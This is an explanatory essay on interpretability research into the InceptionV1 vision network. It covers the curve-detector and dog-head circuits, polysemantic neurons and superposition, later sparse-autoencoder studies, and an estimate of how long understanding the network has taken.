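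Coverage also varied a lot between layers. Olah put it at about 80% in early vision, or roughly 845 of the 1,056 neurons. That leaves about 2,155 of the 3,000 well-understood neurons for the later layers, or 24% of the neurons there if the network has 10,000 in total and 45% if it has 5,808. Polysemantic neurons are one reason for the drop, and Bozoukov finds signs of superposition throughout mixed4a to mixed4e. Olah doesn't define "quite well" in his slides, so the 3,000 is best read as an expert's impression of his own progress.

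### The catalogue of early vision

The catalogue came from Olah's plan to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in InceptionV1. For the first five layers, the team grouped the neurons into families, such as line detectors or fur detectors, and published them with files anyone could download. They compared this work to Mendeleev's sorting of the chemical elements, which was useful long before anyone had a theory to explain it.

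The team spent months on the ten curve detectors, which they had expected to take a week, but only a few minutes on many other neurons. They suspected that some of the neuron families were real groupings in the network, but called others categories of convenience or said they had little confidence in them. They left open whether the whole scheme reflects the network or is just a helpful but arbitrary way to organize it.

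Neurons are harder to sort into families in deeper layers. In conv2d0, as Dynamically Typed noted, 85% of the neurons fall into two families, one for lines and one for contrasting colours. In conv2d2, line detectors account for about a quarter of the neurons, alongside detectors for tiny curves, corners and textures. By mixed3b there are more than a dozen families, from simple colour detectors to detectors for object boundaries and crude heads. Many other neurons in mixed3b have no simple description because they are too complicated for a label like "line" but not specific enough for one like "ear". Some seem to be on the way to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. This difficulty affects the overall figure because mixed3b contains 480 of the catalogue's 1,056 neurons.

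A catalogue entry is a weak form of explanation. The catalogue appeared in April 2020 and covered all 1,056 neurons, yet two months later Olah claimed good coverage of only about 80% of early vision. By his estimate, about 210 neurons had an entry but no good explanation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later found features in these layers that no single neuron reveals, so even a perfect list of neurons would have missed some features.

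### From names to computations

Three achievements are easy to confuse: naming a neuron, explaining how earlier neurons produce its response, and explaining why the network gives an image a particular label.

Naming a neuron is the easiest part, but the name can still be wrong. Net Dissect, an automated method that matches neurons to labelled concepts, linked neuron 372 most closely to cats, but the team concluded that it actually detects whiskers pointing left. Even an accurate name can mislead readers about how the network uses a neuron. For example, layer mixed3a has triangle detectors built from line detectors, but later neurons often seem to use them just to detect several edges at once.

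Explaining a neuron's computation means showing how it produces its response, as well as what it responds to. The weights of the black-and-white detector in mixed3a, for example, show how it detects the absence of colour: nearly all the large ones are negative and come from colour detectors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that there are three colour detectors, each with a weight of −1, and that the constant b is 2. On a grey patch all three output 0, so the neuron outputs 2. If any one of them outputs 3, the sum is −1 and the ReLU turns it into 0. The neuron therefore computes roughly "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or colour 3)". The team read the same logic from the real weights.

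An explanation like this requires understanding the neurons at both ends of each weight, so coverage of connections falls faster than coverage of neurons. If people understand 80% of the neurons in each of two neighbouring layers, and the connections are spread evenly, they understand both ends of 64% of the connections (0.8 × 0.8). If they understand 45% of the neurons, the share of connections drops to about 20%, and at 24% it drops to about 6%. These are upper limits, because knowing both ends of a connection doesn't explain its weight. The faster fall in coverage of connections is probably the main reason the project has so many named neurons in the later layers and so few worked-out circuits.

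### Dogs facing left and right

The most interesting circuit the team described beyond early vision is the one for dog heads, although they only sketched it. InceptionV1 has many neurons for detecting dogs because ImageNet contains about a hundred breeds.

One of these neurons is 4b:409. Olah asked how one could know that it detects dog heads, and not just snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. Its feature visualization shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head. This is decent evidence for dog heads over either alternative, though later studies criticized feature visualization.

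*Zoom In* also describes how the network computes such a detector. The circuit spans four layers. Over three of them, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other at each step. The network then combines the two in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases". The positions of the weights also fit this account. For instance, the neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side.

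A simplified version shows why the inhibition is useful. Let L be the evidence that the eyes, snout and fur in an image fit a head facing left, and R the evidence that they fit a head facing right. The pathways compute

left = max(0, L − R) and right = max(0, R − L),

and the final neuron adds the two results. For a head facing left, with L = 5 and R = 1, the final neuron outputs 4. For a head facing right it also outputs 4. For a jumble of dog parts that fits both directions equally well, with L = R = 5, it outputs 0. A cruder neuron that simply added L and R would output 6 for either head and 10 for the jumble. Olah and his colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had found the more sophisticated solution.

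However, they added in a note that eyes, fur and other parts of a head also influence the later detectors more directly, without passing through the left and right pathways. In the simplified version, this adds a term d × (L + R) to the final neuron:

| Strength of the direct route (d) | Head facing left | Jumble of parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

With d = 1, the final neuron cannot distinguish a head from a jumble, even though both pathways work as described. The sketch gives no value for d, so it explains one route to the neuron's response but not how much of the response comes by that route. When Olah removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the direct routes did not make up for the loss, which suggests that they are not enough on their own.

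Even a complete account of the dog-head neuron would not explain the network's answer. Szegedy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of ImageNet with two of its categories, the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, which look very much alike. InceptionV1 chooses the label with the higher score, and the difference between the two scores is

Σ [w(husky, k) − w(Eskimo dog, k)] × h(k),

plus a constant. Here k runs over the 1,024 neurons of the last module, and h(k) is the average response of neuron k across the image. Anything that supports both labels equally cancels out. A signal for "dog head" can help to explain why the network doesn't answer "fire engine", but it says almost nothing about why it chose one breed over the other. Five more modules also lie between 4b:409 and the scores, and the sketch doesn't cover them.

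The removal test has the same limit. It shows that the network can't classify right-facing animals correctly without the detector, but not how the later layers turn the detector's response into a label, or why they produce a particular wrong label when it is removed.

Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about circuits. None of the nine articles in the thread does this for any of the 1,000 labels. In his 2020 talk, Olah proposed fully understanding a single network as a challenge for the field, with InceptionV1 as the obvious candidate. He wrote that no one yet understood any non-trivial network, and asked how to formalize the goal. Without an answer, it isn't clear what 100% coverage would mean beyond having a story for every neuron.

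### Articles that never appeared

*Zoom In* promised detailed studies of individual features and broad overviews of all the features that the team understood. The only overview published covers the first five layers, so most of the 3,000 neurons in Olah's estimate don't appear in one. *Zoom In* also promised an in-depth article on the dog-head circuit, which would test the team's theory by editing the weights, but the Distill thread doesn't contain one.

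Distill introduced the first article on curve detectors as one of three. The three were to cover the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison between models. *Curve Circuits* was the second, and the comparison never appeared in the thread. Olah mentioned "multiple unpublished drafts" on circuits in his talk, so some of the missing work may have been at least partly written. He left OpenAI at the end of 2020, before several of the thread's articles were published.

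The missing comparison is arguably the greater loss, because it could have tested universality. *Zoom In* shows curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four networks, but warns that similar-looking neurons may differ in important ways. It proposes characterizing several features carefully in many models, then showing that the same weights connect them in each. In the 2021 interview, Olah said that different networks were "literally learning the same weights", but the thread never included the comparison that would have let others check this for the curve detectors.

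## Neurons with several meanings, and the curve detectors that were missed

The neuron 4e:55, in the seventh of InceptionV1's nine modules, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these things share some subtle property and concluded that they don't. In the neuron's feature visualizations they saw a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, a major challenge for the project, and none of the thread's later articles resolved it.

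Researchers have since tightened the definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also requires that changing the neuron's response alter the network's behaviour on each of the things it responds to. *Zoom In* presents evidence only about what 4e:55 responds to.

### Twenty-five links in one weight

If the two neurons connected by a weight each have five meanings, that weight covers 5 × 5 = 25 possible links between meanings.

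A smaller case shows why nobody can interpret these links separately. Suppose an earlier neuron outputs 4 for a cat face and also for a car front, a later neuron responds to cat tails and to trucks, and the weight between them is +0.5. The earlier neuron adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the later one whether the photograph shows a cat face or a car front. The weight may be positive because a car front is evidence for a truck, or because a cat face is evidence that a tail is nearby. It could also be a compromise between several links, with other neurons cancelling the unwanted ones through negative weights. The weight is 0.5 in all these cases, so a researcher would have to work out the roles of many other neurons before interpreting it.

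Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" a network into a larger one whose neurons each have one meaning, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. In 2020 they had no working method for either.

### A car among the dogs

The circuits researchers had a clue about why neurons with several meanings form. The car detector in mixed4c, built from window and wheel detectors, seems to respond only to cars. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors, although one would expect it to build a better car detector.

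The network separates cars from dogs one layer before it mixes them, so the mixing isn't due to an inability to separate them. Olah and colleagues suggested that the mixing, which they called superposition, saves neurons for more important tasks. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

Here is an invented example with three features and two neurons. Neuron A outputs 4 for a dog facing left, and neuron B outputs 4 for a dog facing right. A car makes both output 4. Three neurons in the next layer then compute

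left dog = max(0, A − B), right dog = max(0, B − A), car = max(0, A + B − 4).

| At this position | A | B | Left dog | Right dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog facing left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| dog facing right | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| car | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| car and dog facing left | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| two dogs facing opposite ways | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When only one feature is present, the next layer recovers it exactly, although A and B are both polysemantic. A dog facing right contributes −4 to the "left dog" neuron, and the ReLU turns this into 0. A single dog contributes +4 to the "car" neuron, and the constant −4 cancels it.

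When two features are present, they interfere. A car next to a left-facing dog produces a car reading of 8 instead of 4. Two dogs facing opposite ways produce the same outputs as a car, so any later neuron that relies on A and B responds to both in the same way. Because of the constant, a faint car that gives A = B = 2 produces a car reading of 0.

Superposition therefore works well only for sparse features, meaning features that are usually absent. If each of the three features appears independently at 1% of positions, about 1% of the positions with at least one feature have two or more. If each appears at 30% of positions, the share rises to 33%.

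Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can lead networks to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and reconstruct all five. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

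A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a layer of 480 neurons, such as mixed3b, could represent far more than 480 features. Elhage and his colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear which of their findings would carry over to real networks, and their experiments don't show how many features InceptionV1 stores.

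### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

In the example, neither A nor B represents cars, but the direction in which both rise together does. A researcher who examines one neuron at a time won't find it. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that searches for such directions automatically. It works as follows:

1. Researchers record the layer's responses at many positions in many images. In the example, each record is a pair of numbers (A, B).
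2. An encoder calculates a strength for every entry in a dictionary, which usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons. Each strength is a weighted sum of the responses plus a constant, followed by a ReLU.
3. A decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results, in an attempt to rebuild the original record.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce the squared error of the rebuilt record plus λ times the sum of the strengths, where λ is a number that the researchers choose.
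5. A person looks at what activates each entry and tries to name it.

The penalty on strengths separates the features. Two entries that copied A and B would rebuild every record perfectly, but both would be polysemantic. With those entries, rebuilding a car takes strengths of 4 and 4, a total of 8. An entry that points halfway between them, in the direction (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds the same car with a single strength of about 5.7. Both give zero error, but the separate entry for cars has the lower penalty.

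The saving arises only when a car appears, so common features tend to get entries before rare ones. A high λ leaves fewer entries active at once but makes the rebuilt records less accurate. The autoencoder also can't undo a collision, so it will still encode two dogs facing opposite ways as a car.

### Gorton's return to early vision

By 2023, researchers had used sparse autoencoders to extract interpretable features from language models. Liv Gorton then took the method back to the network where the problem had first come up. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, which appeared in June 2024 and at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Gorton trained one autoencoder on each of the five early-vision layers. Multiplying the published dictionary factors by the number of neurons gives these sizes:

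| Layer | Part studied | Neurons | Factor | Dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | whole layer | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | whole layer | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | whole layer | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 |

Most positions in a photograph show background and produce small responses, so Gorton sampled ten positions per image, favouring those with strong responses. Each autoencoder trained on 5 billion samples, but only roughly 10 million of them were different, because training went through the data about 500 times. Gorton also had to check that the network was the one from 2020. The popular PyTorch copy differed slightly from the original in one normalization step, which changed its behaviour significantly, so Gorton corrected it.

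Some of the new features explain neurons that had been hard to describe, such as neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the original team could not categorize. The autoencoder splits it into detectors for gradual changes in brightness at various angles, for colour contrast and for edges. Other features refine an existing description. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to object boundaries, more strongly when there is fur on one side, and the autoencoder splits it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

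The result about curves matters most here because the team had studied the curve neurons more thoroughly than any others. They had claimed that the ten neurons span all orientations, but their plot in *Curve Detectors* had two large gaps and several smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which have two preferred orientations, only partly fill these gaps. Gorton ran the team's drawn-curve test on the dictionary entries. Some entries closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps. The team had seen that neurons were missing, but not that combinations of neurons in the layer represent those orientations anyway.

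One of the double-curve neurons, mixed3b/359, looked like a clear case of superposition. The autoencoder split it mainly into two features that each detected a single orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with higher penalties. As the penalty rose, the third feature's strongest response fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. A higher penalty would tend to weaken all the responses, so this growth suggests that the single-curve features were taking over from the third. But the trend covers only three settings for one neuron, and the third feature did not disappear.

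Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents chosen examples that are meant to be typical, but makes no systematic case that they are. Gorton also doesn't give the share of dictionary entries that a person can interpret. The evidence for the new curve detectors, which consists of photographs, feature visualizations and drawn curves, is thinner than for the old ones. Unlike the original team with the ten neurons, Gorton didn't trace how earlier layers compute the new features or rebuild them by hand.

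The first autoencoders also missed some features because they were trained on single branches. In an appendix added later, autoencoders trained on the whole of mixed3b show that many features spread across branches, whereas Gorton had assumed that a feature would mostly stay within the branch best suited to it. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch has only about 80% of its positive weight there.

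### Families and later layers

In October 2024, Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* used a related method to examine whether the families in the original catalogue, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), exist in the network or were imposed by the people who sorted the neurons. Gorton recorded mixed3b's responses to 32 versions of each photograph (16 rotations and their mirror images). The dictionary had to predict all 32 responses from the response to the original alone. Each entry therefore includes a record of how its feature changes under rotation, so a program can check whether two entries are rotated copies of each other.

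The entries formed clusters that largely match the 2020 families and are more distinct than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The method also found, without human help, that a curve feature matches itself only after a full turn, while a line feature does so after half a turn. These results are moderately good evidence that the families are real. The method compares entries under rotation, so rotated copies were likely to end up together, but it didn't require the clusters to agree with the team's labels.

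Bozoukov then studied the layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, where polysemantic neurons had hindered the original team. Large dictionaries often contain many "dead" entries that never activate. To reduce their number, Bozoukov used a variant that keeps only the 32 strongest entries for each record and needs no penalty. Each dictionary had 16 entries per neuron and was trained on about a billion records.

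Many features in the 5×5 branches concern animals. In mixed4b they mostly respond to an animal's pose or its position in the image, and by mixed4d and mixed4e they seem specific to particular species. Colour features tend to use the 1×1 branch of mixed4d. Bozoukov also sketches a small circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed an animal-face feature in mixed4c. That feature feeds others for fluffy white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. The left and right cases merge much as they do in the dog-head circuit from *Zoom In*.

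The evidence for specialization is suggestive at best. Bozoukov counts the animal-face feature as specialized because neurons in the 5×5 branch make up around 40% of its "total norm", or length. That branch has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, so an even spread would give 12.5% if the figure compares squared lengths, or about 35% (the square root of 1/8) if it compares plain lengths. Only in the first case is 40% well above an even spread. Bozoukov traced the circuit by removing a feature and seeing what changed most in the next layer, rather than by reading the weights.

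Bozoukov gives examples but no full catalogue. One of the autoencoders covers mixed4e, the layer that contains 4e:55, but Bozoukov doesn't report what became of that neuron. Bozoukov credits Gorton with extracting interpretable features from polysemantic neurons in the last module, mixed5b, and with finding a circuit that connects mixed5b to the previous module. Researchers can now study parts of the network that they couldn't in 2020, but nobody has published a catalogue of the later layers comparable to the one for early vision.

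### A list of detectors or a continuous angle

The total number of curve detectors, including any the 2020 study missed, may depend on the size of the dictionary.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on the simplest continuous feature, a set of points on a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 dictionary entries, the autoencoder divided the circle into arcs and assigned one entry to each. If n directions are evenly spaced and the autoencoder rebuilds each point on a circle of radius 1 from the nearest direction alone, the worst error is sin(180°/n), which is 0.71 for 4 entries, 0.38 for 8 and 0.13 for 24. The error keeps shrinking as entries are added, so there is no true number of entries. On this view, a larger dictionary would always contain further "missing" curve detectors.

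Michaud and his colleagues also looked for signs of this in InceptionV1. In a dictionary of 7,680 entries for mixed3b, a meaningful fraction pointed in almost the same direction as another entry. Many entries sharing one continuous feature would produce this pattern, but the researchers warned that some might be plain duplicates, which the penalty does little to discourage. They also found evidence against endless subdivision. When the artificial points varied in strength as well as angle, which the researchers considered more realistic, extra entries stopped helping after about two per dimension.

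Fel and colleagues, whose 2026 study found that the curve detectors all read from one continuous manifold, used a dictionary in which each entry is a block of several directions instead of one. A single entry can therefore represent a whole range of related values. They first tested the method on artificial data made of known circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

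In InceptionV1, a single block responded to curves at every orientation. Fel and his colleagues gave it 16 dimensions and rotated a drawn curve through a full turn. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the block's response. The largest (59%) repeats once per turn and so identifies the curve's orientation. The second repeats twice (18%) and the third three times (12%).

The pattern that repeats twice suggests another interpretation of double-curve neurons. A neuron might compute max(0, cos 2(θ − θ₀) − c), where θ is the curve's orientation, θ₀ is a preferred orientation and c is a constant. It would then respond both at θ₀ and at the opposite orientation. Fel and his colleagues use this to explain some families of curve neurons that repeat every 180 degrees. If the two orientations of mixed3b/359 are roughly opposite, the remainder that persisted in Gorton's experiment might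 be a real part of how the layer represents angle rather than a failure of the autoencoder. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The two descriptions can both be correct. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah points out that one can treat a continuous feature as an infinite collection of one-dimensional ones. He suggests testing whether the values in between mean something. For example, if a network represents midnight on Tuesday as between Tuesday and Wednesday, this favours treating the days as one continuous feature. Curves pass this test easily, because a curve can have any angle between those of two detectors. But the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the ten detectors are still real steps in the network's computation even if together they represent a single angle.

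What the team missed in 2020 depends on how we describe the layer. If it contains a list of separate detectors, the team found ten and missed several others, and someone could in principle find the rest. But if the layer represents a continuous angle, no complete list exists. In that case the team missed the variable itself, though they had sampled it at ten points, and Gorton's new features are further samples of it. The second description seems better to me for curves because the responses change so smoothly with angle, but the evidence for it in InceptionV1 comes mainly from one block in one study.

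On either description, the claim that ten neurons cover every orientation needed correcting about four years after *Curve Detectors* appeared. The network's weights hadn't changed, but researchers now had a tool that could look for features across neurons. Most of what the team had written about each of the ten neurons held up, including what it responds to and how earlier layers produce that response, but their account of the family as a whole did not. Most other neurons in InceptionV1 have been studied much less closely, so their descriptions are probably more open to revision.

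## When the lag starts and ends, and what filled the years

The usual figure for how long InceptionV1 took to understand is about six years, counted from the 2014 paper to the Circuits articles of 2020 and 2021. Other defensible dates give anything from nine months to more than twelve years. The release-to-understanding lag is

lag = (date when somebody publishes a named level of understanding) − (date when people could first inspect the trained network).

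The start of the lag depends on whether we count from when Google's own staff had access to the model or from when anyone with a computer did. The end depends on how much understanding we require, from a few pictures of what neurons respond to up to an account of the whole network.

### A paper in 2014 and a file in 2015

Szegedy and his colleagues posted their paper on 17 September 2014. It describes the network's layout but doesn't include the trained weights. Outsiders could have trained a network with the same layout, but its weights would have been different, so they needed Google's weights file to examine neuron 3b:379.

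The network's file is small, at about 28 megabytes. Wolfram's *Inception V1 Trained on ImageNet Competition Data*, a catalogue entry for a copy of the network, lists 6,998,552 parameters, which take up four bytes each. The entry gives 2014 as the year of Google's release, but this probably refers to when the network first appeared rather than when it could be downloaded.

The circuits researchers worked with Lucid, a toolkit that loads InceptionV1 with one line of code. The model's weights probably come from inception5h.zip, a file Google hosted for users of TensorFlow, its machine-learning software. The instructions for *Android Tensorflow Sample*, a demonstration app for phones, have users download this file because it was too large to include with the code. Subhash_Reddy asked what the file's name meant in *inception5h vs inception v4 what is 5h*, and another programmer replied that the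 file is equivalent to Inception V1.

Google made TensorFlow public on 9 November 2015, so outsiders could hardly have used a TensorFlow file before then. The file may have been uploaded later, but the exact day is uncertain. Another trained copy, a companion to the 2014 paper, was on GitHub by 26 October 2015, though its weights may be different. Outsiders therefore got their first realistic chance to study the network about 14 months after the paper.

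The paper's date is the better starting point for measuring the circuits project's lag, because the project's earliest work took place inside Google. The later date is better for judging how quickly outsiders could have explained the network.

### From nine months to more than twelve years

The earliest candidate for an end date is mid-2015, when Google released DeepDream, a program that alters a photograph to exaggerate whatever a network's neurons detect in it. Its dog-filled pictures showed that the network had learned recognizable things, but they didn't show which neuron did what. The table gives the interval from each start date to DeepDream and to five later end dates.

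| End point | Date | Level of understanding | Years from the paper | Years from the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDream | mid-2015 | striking pictures of what layers detect | 0.8 | earlier than the file |
| *Feature Visualization* | November 2017 | pictures for neurons in all nine modules | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| First analysis of weights | mid-2018 | early, unpublished accounts of how neurons work | 3.8 | 2.6 |
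| *Zoom In* | 10 March 2020 | several circuits in outline | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| *Curve Circuits* | 30 January 2021 | one algorithm in detail, with a handmade copy | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Full understanding | not reached by 5 December 2026 | every neuron and connection | more than 12.2 | more than 11.1 |

"Six years" is a fair summary of two of these rows if one counts from the paper. Even in those rows, the dates record when the team published its results, and it understood some of them earlier. Olah and colleagues note that Olah had presented the ideas of *Zoom In* in a 2019 keynote. *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, also reports that the team had set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, which is the main result of *Curve Circuits*. People could therefore rebuild the curve detectors by March 2020 at the latest, which shortens that lag from 6.4 years to 5.5.

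The last row needs a definition of full understanding. Gabriel Goh, a member of the team, offered one in November 2019 in the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). The essay describes Olah's hope of turning a neural network into code that people can read, even if the code is as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. When a reader asked how faithful such code would have to be, Goh answered that it should be able to replace the original network with no effect on final accuracy. He would accept rounding weights and dropping those that make no difference, but he didn't want an approximation. Asked whether anybody had tried this on a toy network of 100 neurons, he replied that the team was working through "a fairly sophisticated vision model".

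Nobody has published a replacement of that kind for InceptionV1, so the 12.2 years in the table are a lower bound on the time to full understanding. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If a medical study ends while a patient is still alive, for example, the researchers know only that the patient survived for at least that long. The bound for InceptionV1 grows every day, whether or not anyone is working on the network, and it could grow forever because nothing guarantees that someone will finish.

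### Waiting

The 6.4 years from the paper to *Curve Circuits* divide roughly as follows:

- 0.8 years until DeepDream, with little published work on this network's insides
- 3.0 years, from mid-2015 to mid-2018, in which researchers mainly developed ways to picture what neurons detect
- 1.7 years, from mid-2018 to *Zoom In*, in which the team studied weights
- 0.9 years between *Zoom In* and the full account of the curve circuit

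On this count, only an eighth of the lag was waiting. But the project's distinctive idea was to explain neurons through their weights, and 3.8 years, or 59% of the total, passed before Olah began to do so. The second count is higher because it includes the years when researchers were inventing tools but not yet studying the weights.

The wait was long partly because few people thought the attempt would succeed. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes. Olah told 80,000 Hours that a colleague he respected had once dismissed all interpretability research as "bullshit". Even the circuits team had expected to find something messy in the weights.

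Career incentives were another reason. As evhub points out, machine-learning researchers mostly earned jobs and promotions with conference papers that set benchmark records, and a careful description of one old network doesn't do that. Olah helped found Distill partly to give such work a venue that universities and employers would recognize.

Neither obstacle has to do with how hard InceptionV1 is to understand. Olah and colleagues make a similar point about the microscope, which scientists barely used for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published his drawings of what he had seen through one. We can infer a lot about scientists' interests from such a long delay, but very little about cells.

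### Inventing the tools

Olah said in 2021 that he had worked on interpretability on and off for about seven years, so he started around the time InceptionV1 appeared. Several of his early approaches failed. He tried to use topology to describe how networks bend and stretch their data, but this worked only for trivial systems. He then tried to compress a layer's activity into a few dimensions that a person could look at, which didn't work very well either. Later he tried to understand each neuron and its connections, an approach he called "almost stupidly simple".

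Researchers still needed tools to make the optimized images informative, and *Feature Visualization* records some of the trial and error. Images optimized for the probability of a label tended to come out badly. One suspected cause was the formula that turns the network's scores into probabilities, but a mathematically equivalent target that avoids the formula did no better. Strong guidance from a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, did help.

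Weights needed a tool of their own. A neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed4d has 5 × 5 × 512 = 12,800 incoming weights once the bottleneck is multiplied out, far too many to take in at once. *Visualizing Weights* recommends a simple trick, which approximates each weight as

w(x, y, i) ≈ c₁(x, y) f₁(i) + c₂(x, y) f₂(i) + c₃(x, y) f₃(i).

Here x and y give the position in the 5×5 square, and i is the input neuron. Each f describes a group of input neurons that tend to have similar weights, and each c shows where in the square that group matters. Keeping only the three c values at each position reduces the 12,800 numbers to 75, which can be shown as red, green and blue in one small picture. A person can then look at dozens of neurons side by side and pick out the ones with an interesting arrangement.

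Researchers need to build most such tools only once. Anyone studying InceptionV1 today can use Lucid and OpenAI Microscope, a website with feature visualizations and strongly activating photographs for the model's neurons. However, sparse autoencoders, the tool for polysemantic neurons, became practical only around 2023, after the circuits project had ended. For the later layers of InceptionV1, tool-building therefore took about nine years.

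### Labour on the network

The author notes show that people worked on the weights partly in turn. After Olah built the first tools, Goh worked out the mechanisms of several neurons and found the first recurring pattern, in which negative weights make a neuron more specialized. Cammarata then took over, traced much larger and deeper circuits, and greatly increased the number of neurons the team could explain. Schubert analysed the high-low frequency detectors, and Petrov, Carter and others built infrastructure.

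According to the notes, Olah noticed in mid-2018 that the curve detectors formed a family, and he soon had early versions of the rotation and drawn-curve tests. He worked out roughly how the network builds curves from lines and edges, and made the first handmade version. Cammarata filled in the details, including a type of line detector that nobody on the team had noticed. Studying the family took months instead of the expected week, though the researchers also reported that they had understood its basics at first glance.

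Both statements can be true because they refer to different levels of understanding. A person can guess that 3b:379 detects curves after a few seconds with a feature visualization and some photographs. The team spent the months showing that the guess was right, finding out how the neuron detects curves, and building a copy. In some of that time, they also developed methods they could use on other neurons, such as drawn stimuli and edits to circuits.

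Routine work took up little of those months. Cammarata's blind labelling of 800 photographs, for example, would take less than three and a half hours at 15 seconds each. Deciding which tests would be decisive and interpreting the unexpected results must have taken much longer.

### A rough estimate of the effort

The team published no record of its hours, so the total has to be estimated. *Zoom In* has six authors. If all six had worked on InceptionV1 full-time from mid-2018 to the end of 2020, they would have spent 15 person-years. That is almost certainly too high, because they had other projects and several of them mainly built infrastructure. Olah and colleagues also mention "thousands of hours" of studying individual neurons. If that means 2,000 to 6,000 hours, it comes to 1 to 3 person-years at 1,800 hours a year, but this leaves out most of the programming and writing. The total is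 probably around 5 person-years, though this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

Either way, the effort was tiny. It was comparable to a few doctoral theses, spent on a network that thousands of engineers used.

The same kind of arithmetic gives an idea of how much work finishing would take. If the "months" spent on the ten curve detectors came to six person-months, each neuron took 0.05 person-years. At that rate, all of the roughly 10,000 neurons would take 500 person-years, which is a century for five people or six months for 1,000. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that having 1,000 people systematically audit a network "doesn't seem entirely crazy" if the stakes were high enough.

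This estimate could be too high or too low. Families of similar neurons and existing tools would reduce the work. Later neurons would increase it, because they depend on longer chains of earlier ones and many have several meanings, which no number of people could have separated reliably in 2020 without the right method. Still, the calculation suggests that the number of people working on the network matters at least as much to the lag as the network's difficulty does, and the length of the lag alone doesn't show how many people that was.

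### Why the work stopped

Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, when he left with several colleagues to start what became Anthropic. Amodei, who left with him, writes that they decided to apply interpretability to language models and developed the mathematics and software for it in 2021. Olah wanted to study large models because he thought they were probably the greatest source of risk from AI in the foreseeable future.

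Before he left, the team had already begun to shift its attention from InceptionV1 to CLIP, a newer OpenAI network that matches images with captions. In March 2021, they reported finding neurons in CLIP that respond to a person's face, to drawings of that person and to the person's written name. They had seen nothing like this in InceptionV1.

Soon afterwards, on 2 July, Distill (2021) announced that the journal would pause for a year, and perhaps indefinitely, because its volunteer editors were burnt out. They had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article. Olah and Cammarata, two of the main researchers on the curve detectors, were among the four people who drafted the announcement, so they had also been helping to run the journal.

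The Circuits thread more likely ended because its lead researcher left to work on a different kind of model than because Distill paused. Distill allowed existing threads to continue, and the last Circuits article had come out three months before the pause. None of these accounts suggests that the team stopped because it couldn't explain the remaining neurons. Polysemantic neurons may have made InceptionV1 less attractive to continue with, but Anthropic's researchers met the same problem in language models and kept going.

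The lag to full understanding has lasted 12.2 years so far, and 5.8 of those years came after *Curve Circuits*, when only a handful of people still worked on the network. Nearly half of this lower bound therefore reflects a decision to study something else.

### What would take less time today

The wait before research starts would shrink the most, if people cared about the network. Amodei counts interpretability teams at several major AI companies, along with specialized firms, non-profits and academic groups, so research on a new model no longer has to wait for the field to exist. Researchers also wouldn't need to repeat much of the tool-building, at least for a network similar to one they have already studied. The labour would remain, and the obvious hope is to have AI do it.

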